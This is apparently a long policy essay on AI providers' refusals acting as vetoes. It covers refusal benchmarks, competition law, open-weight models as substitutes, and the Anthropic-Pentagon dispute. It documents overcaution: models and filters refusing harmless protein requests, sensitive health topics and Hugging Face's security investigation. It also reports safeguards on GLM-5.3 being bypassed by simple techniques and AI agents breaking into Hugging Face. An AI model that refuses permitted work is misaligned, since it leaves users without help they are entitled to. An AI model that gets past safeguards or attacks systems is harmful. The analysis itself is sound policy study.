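Responsible providers want one another to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a germ more deadly. *RefusalBench* included 15 requests that asked for harmful results and had no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused these requests at least 95% of the time, including all four Claude models and GPT-5.5. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, so a malicious user refused by the eight strict models could have turned to one of these three.

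*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test, in which 16 models received 200 prompts that a Meta safety classifier had labelled unsafe. The models fully or partly complied 21% of the time. Providers evidently do not refuse uniformly enough to keep dangerous help out of everyone's reach.

Refusing to help build a biological weapon isn't a veto, because nobody is entitled to that help. But if every AI provider weighs the danger and also turns away vaccine researchers, they have created an intended veto, and it is fair to ask them to defend it.

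Companies can also end up refusing the same things without any such decision. Answering questions about sex, illegal drugs or abortion pills may bring a company little income and some bad publicity. If each company declines because it assumes, as Ames did with her client, that a competitor will help, nobody helps, although no company wanted that.

A company can tell which kind of refusal it is making by asking whether it would still refuse if it knew that every competitor had refused too. It would still refuse to help make a nerve agent, and would be relieved that nobody else had helped. But if every competitor had refused to explain what abortion pills do, the company should reconsider its own refusal.

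The two kinds of veto also need different remedies. Companies that refuse intentionally should publish what they refuse and give legitimate users a way to appeal. Unintended vetoes are hard to find because no company sees its competitors' refusals. An outside body could send the same lawful requests to every provider each month and publish those that no provider answered. Dai and colleagues' system already does something like this for social issues, but only for two companies.

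### When agreeing to refuse breaks competition law

Competition law generally lets a company decide on its own what it will do for its customers, even if it chooses to copy its competitors' refusals. The law is stricter when competitors agree. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. These laws usually don't cover refusals that coincide because of shared training data or a common fear of lawsuits, however much they harm users, because the companies didn't agree to refuse.

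The clearest American case about an agreed refusal concerns lawyers. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people at the city's expense, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their agreement was illegal, even though each lawyer could lawfully have decided independently to stop taking cases.

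Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it rested on the premise that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise. AI companies that agreed to slow down on the ground that racing is dangerous would face the same objection. Their case would be stronger than the engineers' because the danger falls on people who aren't their customers, but a court might still reject it.

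The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Sharing evidence about attacks is fairly safe, and American competition authorities said in 2014 that their laws should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. A common safety standard that each company may exceed or ignore is riskier, but usually defensible if outsiders can use it too. An agreement to refuse a class of lawful requests directly removes a choice from customers. An agreement to delay new models, or to cut off a cloud customer that won't join, goes further still and could protect the leading companies from newcomers.

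European law has a more explicit exemption for beneficial agreements. Companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A narrow agreement about weapons might meet these conditions, but a broad one to avoid controversial subjects almost certainly would not.

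This question has become more pressing now that Amodei and OpenAI are calling for common rules. People who favour coordination argue that the risk of a lawsuit discourages the companies from discussing it. An obvious objection is that the largest companies might write rules that suit themselves and present them as safety measures. Both concerns are reasonable, and a public standard addresses them better than a private agreement, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, but informal encouragement from officials would not by itself make a private agreement legal.

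A law that requires refusals would still leave users without substitutes, but it would answer Pepper's complaint about an oligarchy, because voters can remove legislators but not the executives of AI companies. If the companies instead make their own agreement, they should confine it to specified help with weapons and exempt researchers whose work they have checked. An agreement this narrow would be easier to defend in court and would leave users free to go to another provider for everything else.

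## What open-weight models change

An agreement between companies to refuse something covers only the models they run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can't recall the copies people download or answer for what they do with them. Similarly, a lawyer who publishes a book of legal forms can still turn clients away, but she can't stop the book's owners from using it.

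In principle, open-weight models remove the problem of the last provider, because a person who holds a copy doesn't need the consent of the companies that refuse. That person can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

Providers can cut off access to closed models, whose weights stay private. In June 2026 the American government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which many people regarded as the most advanced model in the world, and Anthropic suspended it everywhere, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). Neither the government nor Anthropic could have taken away an open-weight model that customers had already downloaded.

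A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after commercial systems had refused to help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff sent records of the attack to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

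It isn't clear that every closed provider would have refused, since *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names only Claude Opus and Fable as models the staff tried. Hugging Face also had engineers and servers that most attack victims lack, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. Open weights helped because a good enough model existed, it did the work, and the company could run it that day.

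### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it took the top-scoring open model on an index that combines many tests and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright.

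The real gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them for public ones, and that closed-model companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from companies running open models badly for testers.

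Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By October, Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened again.

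The most recent comparison is Raschka (2026). For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same overall score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

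### A refusal that lasts until the next release

If open models keep catching up, a refusal by every closed provider delays a user by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose that on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, every closed provider refused to help the tester from the earlier example, who needed a model that good to examine the hospital device. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's overall score 64 days later. The refusals would only have delayed her if her report was due at Christmas, but they would have amounted to a veto if it was due on 15 October.

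This assumes the overall score is a fair guide to her kind of work. If the lag on security work were six or seven months, she would have to wait until March or April 2027.

How long she waits also depends on which suppliers the hospital allows. If it allowed only American models, she would have had to wait for Ergo, which only matched Fable 5, released in June. On 3 December she would still have had no American open model as good as Fable 5.1.

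A real case shows a similar delay. According to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download a model with broadly similar abilities about 20 weeks after Anthropic restricted its own.

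Researchers at Anthropic compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which also reports that the selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those 20 weeks were a delay for a security firm that Anthropic hadn't approved, but a useful warning for people whose suppliers repaired their software in the meantime.

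When closed providers refuse a company, waiting for open-weight models to catch up solves the problem only if the difficulty of the company's work stays fixed. A company that must keep up with rivals or attackers using the newest closed models stays several months behind them for as long as the closed providers refuse it.

### Open models refuse requests too

Open-weight developers also train their models to refuse. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, turned down even more of the harmless protein requests in *RefusalBench* than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, and their models avoid some political requests about China.

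Open models have been much more willing to help with security work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly interfered with the testing. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, later tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model helped with attacks without objecting. So the tester could probably get an open model to help her, while a biologist using Kimi K2.6 as published might do worse than with a closed model, and few biologists know how to alter a model.

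Most people don't run large models on their own machines. They use a company that hosts the model and charges for each request. The company has its own rules on acceptable use, may add its own filter, and can stop offering the model. Using a hosted open model therefore means relying on another provider with its own refusal policy.

An open-weight model has an advantage over a closed one because several hosts can offer it, and none of them needs the developer's continuing approval to keep running its copy. A user whom one host turns away can look for the same model elsewhere. The hosts may still share a fear, for example of a government that objects to Chinese software.

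### The cost of running a trillion parameters

The main cost of running a model privately is memory. Each parameter typically takes about one byte, or half a byte if the user compresses the model and accepts some loss of quality, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or 500 when compressed. Nvidia's Rubin R200, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

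| Model | Parameters | Memory, one byte each | Rubin chips needed | Memory, half a byte each | Rubin chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 320 GB | 2 | 160 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 744 GB | 3 | 372 GB | 2 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 4 | 550 GB | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 2,400 GB | 9 | 1,200 GB | 5 |

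These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory for each conversation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and Forkast give the sizes of the two GLM models. GLM-5.3 needs less than half the memory of its predecessor, so a stronger model doesn't always need a bigger machine.

A server with eight data-centre chips has typically cost several hundred thousand dollars, before electricity and staff. A bank, a university or a large security company can afford one, but a freelance tester can't. She might rent chips instead. At an illustrative $5 per chip per hour, four chips for an eight-hour day would cost $160. The rental company can still close her account, though it usually knows little about what its customers run.

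Hosted models are much cheaper for occasional use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long test using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For most refused users, money is therefore a smaller obstacle than not knowing that these services exist.

Someone who runs models only on her own computer has to accept a much weaker one. Tom's Hardware gives Qwen 3.8-27B a score of 20 on an index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scores 65. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, she would wait up to a year for a model she can run herself to match today's best.

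In the earlier example, all four providers refused 70 of 1,000 users. Suppose an open-weight model is good enough for 50 of those 70, and 30 of the 50 know about it and can reach it. The number of vetoes then falls from 70 to 40. The 20 people whose work is too hard for an open model may also have the most specialised needs, since providers guard their strongest capabilities most closely.

### Who will keep publishing them

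People can keep the open-weight models they have already downloaded, but those models become outdated. If every developer had stopped publishing weights after 4 November, users could have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely, but its lag behind new closed models would have grown by a month every month. Open weights protect against future refusals only if companies keep spending large sums on strong models and then giving them away.

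Several companies became less open with their models in 2026. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a September review by the research firm RedMonk. Meta, which had published its Llama models, kept its new flagship, Muse Spark, closed. Moonshot AI tightened the licence for Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of Qwen 3.8-Max but left its small version free. RedMonk also found that developers were waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks. Alibaba then kept the larger Qwen 4 closed, and Google had published no new generation of its open Gemma models since April, according to Tom's Hardware.

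Some companies moved in the opposite direction. Amazon published Ergo, and the American company Thinking Machines released a small open model in late November. RedMonk counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form. Nvidia can profit from open models by selling chips, and Alibaba by selling cloud services. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have less obvious ways to recover their costs, although China's government supports both.

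Open developers may also depend on the companies whose refusals their models are supposed to make up for. Western companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, though several Chinese developers deny relying on it. Closed companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, and the United States has restricted access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the defences and chip restrictions together might lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones from between three and six months to nine. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, but the lag can easily grow between good releases.

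Governments can also limit the supply of open models. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions over alleged distillation. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day after the letter appeared, though they sell closed models.

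A ban would leave existing copies on people's computers, but American hosts would have to stop offering the banned models, and law-abiding businesses would have to stop using them. Ergo would then be the strongest open model available to those businesses, and they would wait about six months for a legal substitute rather than two or three.

### Protection for lawful users and for attackers

Open weights limit how far a few companies can decide what other people may lawfully do. Pepper worried about lawyers having this power. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just a few closed developers. Z.ai profits from this view, but AISI, which has no such interest, also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their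 data private and adapt the model, and no provider can change or withdraw it while they depend on it.

People whom every provider was right to refuse can use the same copies. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so AISI describes the risk from releasing highly capable cyber models as persistent and irreversible. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

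Fasano and colleagues found in simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models they tried. Their employer competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so independent tests would be more convincing. Even perfect safeguards on the published version would not solve the problem if users could alter their copies.

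It is uncertain whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. A critic replies that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. The critic has the better argument about hospitals, which often depend on old equipment and on suppliers to repair it. Hugging Face could defend itself quickly because it is a software company.

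The balance also differs between requests. An open model that explains abortion law, discusses sex or summarises medical research protects many people from needless refusals and puts few others at risk. Help with nerve agents or attacks on power stations benefits few users and could harm many people. A developer can't easily publish a model that gives the harmless help without the dangerous help, because one model may provide both. AISI points to measures in training, auditing and access that could reduce the danger, but says that none guarantees safety. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk when models with the same abilities are already public, but the first company to publish a new dangerous ability can't make that argument.

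For the few abilities that could hurt many people, withholding the weights is the better policy, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai's two weeks were probably too short for that. Withholding the weights would leave legitimate users dependent on closed companies to approve them, and Hugging Face needed help within hours. A company that keeps such a model closed should approve defenders before an emergency and make sure its filters let them work during one.

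## Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon as a test case

Hugging Face could turn to an open-weight model on the day its suppliers' filters blocked it. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took about seven months to replace Anthropic after the two disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The department had far more money and staff than Hugging Face, but it had built Claude into systems it was using in a war.

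### How the dispute began

Anthropic was the first frontier provider to put a model on the government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, later said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

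In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses", a term that bars the supplier from adding limits beyond the law. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. That account comes from Anthropic's own court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

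Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused on 26 February. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and said no military contractor could do business with it. The American military was still using Claude a day later, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

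The two sides disagree even about what Anthropic prohibited. Michael complained in a November interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), published by RedState, a conservative site with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, reports that the company allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Michael may have been describing an older contract, since Anthropic had loosened its terms during the negotiations. If so, the final disagreement was much narrower than he suggested.

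### Were there substitutes?

The Pentagon had other willing suppliers. xAI and OpenAI made agreements with it within days, and Google followed. In NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, Michael names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as companies that accept the department's standard requirements.

OpenAI, however, says it kept some limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published principles in July that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions in its defence contracts. These are close to the limits over which the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, with one added.

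One explanation is that OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound, for instance because they prohibit only what is already illegal. Another is that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's wish to decide when a use had crossed them. OpenAI's summary of its contracts isn't enough to tell which is right. If OpenAI enforces the limits as written, it was never a substitute supplier for the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon would have needed looser terms from xAI or Google.

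Employees of the rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This was a smaller step than persuading their own employers to refuse, and both companies continued to supply the Pentagon.

The quality of the replacements is harder to establish. One official said that rival models "are just behind". By September Michael was telling reporters that users of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements.

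Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the system to an inbox, so the difference may not show that the replacements were worse.

The Pentagon's clearest loss was in cybersecurity. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use Anthropic's most capable cyber model. Michael himself had said in May that Mythos had particular abilities in finding and fixing software weaknesses. OpenAI's Astra came out only in September, so some NSA analysts may have gone months without an equivalent model.

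Switching to the substitutes took much longer than signing contracts with them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated in mid-March that even beginning the transition would take more than a month. Hegseth's deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago".

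However, several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven, according to a BBC report republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

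Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had not disrupted operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both he and Michael had reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources gave a more believable account of the timing than Michael did. Most were anonymous, but there were several, and the department announced the end only when the BBC asked.

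Nobody seems to have published how much money or retraining the change required. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". Analysts had been using Claude with Maven's satellite and drone data to identify possible targets, and officials used it to write briefings for their superiors. A careful department would have to retest each of these uses with the new model. Contractors also bore some of the burden. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* describes companies already replacing Claude in early March, before most of them could have known how far the ban would reach.

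### A transfer of business, with some delay

For most of the Pentagon's work, Anthropic's refusal moved the business to other providers over seven months, while the Pentagon kept using Claude. It probably delayed the cyber analysts who lost Mythos, but it was not a veto in either case.

Much of the disruption also came from the Pentagon's response to the refusal. Anthropic was willing to support every use except the two in dispute, and Clubic reported that the company offered to help move the work to another system. The Pentagon can answer that it had no good reason to keep a supplier it didn't trust, but a customer who closes an account over one refused request can't blame the supplier for all the trouble of moving.

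The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, even said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon only the option of changing its mind. If it was false and another supplier allows both uses, the refusal kept Anthropic from taking part but prevented neither use, much as George's older colleague would have predicted.

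If OpenAI, xAI and Google had all insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic while continuing to supply everything else, the Pentagon would probably have accepted the limits, at least for a time, because expelling all four companies during a war would have meant giving up the best closed models. It could also have built systems for the two prohibited uses on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which Sankar says Maven already runs. Those systems would have been worse and taken longer to arrive, but the Pentagon has the engineers to make them work.

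If all four had refused any military work, the first weeks of the Iran war would have been much harder for the Pentagon, because it had no time to prepare a replacement. It might still have kept using the version of Claude it already had. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after deployment. A supplier has much less control over a model already installed on the customer's network than over a service the customer has to call over the internet.

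### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

Critics of Anthropic call its position a private veto, meaning a supplier's power to rule out lawful uses of its own product, whether or not the customer can buy a substitute.

Michael usually argues that when the military buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the maker doesn't get to say where it may fly. On a podcast, he also described a hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to respond, too little for a human operator, and claimed that Anthropic's answer was, in effect, that the Pentagon should call if it happened. Axios reported that the Pentagon also objected on practical grounds, saying that the boundaries of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are unclear and that the military can't argue over individual cases with a private company.

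The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in a court brief that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute said that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage.

This is Pepper's complaint about an oligarchy of lawyers, with the state as the client. The complaint is weaker here because Pepper was defending private people who need a lawyer to use the law, and the Pentagon doesn't have that problem. But elected politicians direct the Pentagon and Amodei is unelected, which makes the complaint stronger in that way.

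Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Its reason for the weapons limit resembles a lawyer's refusal to take work beyond her competence, which almost nobody calls oligarchy. Aircraft makers also state what their planes can safely do, but a pilot can ignore the manual in an emergency, while an officer can't easily override a refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude.

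The moral argument about surveillance depends partly on what the law already forbids. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Amodei rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Both could be right if the law bans some kinds of surveillance but allows others that Amodei would also call mass surveillance, in which case Parnell's assurance would not rule out everything Amodei objected to.

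OpenAI wants legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". A law would address the objection that nobody elected the companies, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. Europe has not legislated on these uses either. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, so a European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

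Congress could decide what the Pentagon may do with AI without deciding what a company must sell. If it expressly allowed a use that Anthropic thought wrong, Anthropic could still decline to supply AI for it, as a lawyer may decline a lawful case, and the Pentagon would need another supplier. The argument that companies should defer to the law is therefore an argument that they should sell on the customer's terms, which American law seldom requires.

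### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, by 2–1 |
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
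| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld |

Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers. But she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record of evidence that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim." She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors do no business with the company.

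The D.C. Circuit had instead leaned toward the Pentagon since April, when it refused to suspend the "supply chain risk" label while the case went on. In the order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

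The September decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law, as quoted by National Law Review, covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously give it an unwanted function, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on what the company does, not why.

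He also thought the Pentagon's fear of an unreliable model was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence: Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. RedState says that Anthropic itself put into the record news reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

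The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI safety. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before applying such a label, but called this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

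Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law, like the one Lin had applied, as requiring bad intent. She thought Congress meant it for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

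Katsas gave a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, which is that an army can't plan around a tool that may refuse. But his reading of "manipulate" covers every frontier provider, because they all train their models to refuse something. OpenAI says it keeps nearly the same limits as Anthropic. The Secretary must still show a reasonable fear, though judges defer to him heavily on national security. Henderson's reading fits the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" better. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

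The ruling is narrower than Hegseth's original order. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Anthropic can sell to other agencies, and contractors can use Claude for unrelated work.

### Events since the ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. A week later, 17 former security officials, including the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, supported the request. They warned that companies will hesitate to adopt any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

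If they are right, the ruling will make providers' policies more alike by discouraging refusals rather than spreading them. The public might hardly notice, because a company can give the government a different version of its model from the one it sells to everyone else.

The administration urged the D.C. Circuit on 18 November not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will rehear it, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). That is a small sample, though no one has offered a better guide.

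The government is divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September that "we trust Anthropic", and Michael replied the next day that it was still a designated risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Michael repeated the charge on 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could evidently bear the loss, but a smaller provider threatened with the same label might have signed.

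### How the Pentagon differs from an ordinary user

Unlike an ordinary user, the Pentagon could threaten its supplier, bring three competitors onto its networks and keep using the old model for months while it changed over. A business that has built one model into its software faces a similar migration, but it doesn't have Palantir to do the work or a contract large enough to make rivals compete for it.

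Anthropic also stated its refusal during negotiations, so the Pentagon knew exactly which uses were in dispute. Users more often learn of a refusal in the middle of a job. The Pentagon came closest to this when Claude declined questions from the researchers at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved. But if a filter blocks a biologist's harmless protein request, the biologist can rarely get a frontier provider to change anything and has to hope that another company's filter will allow it.
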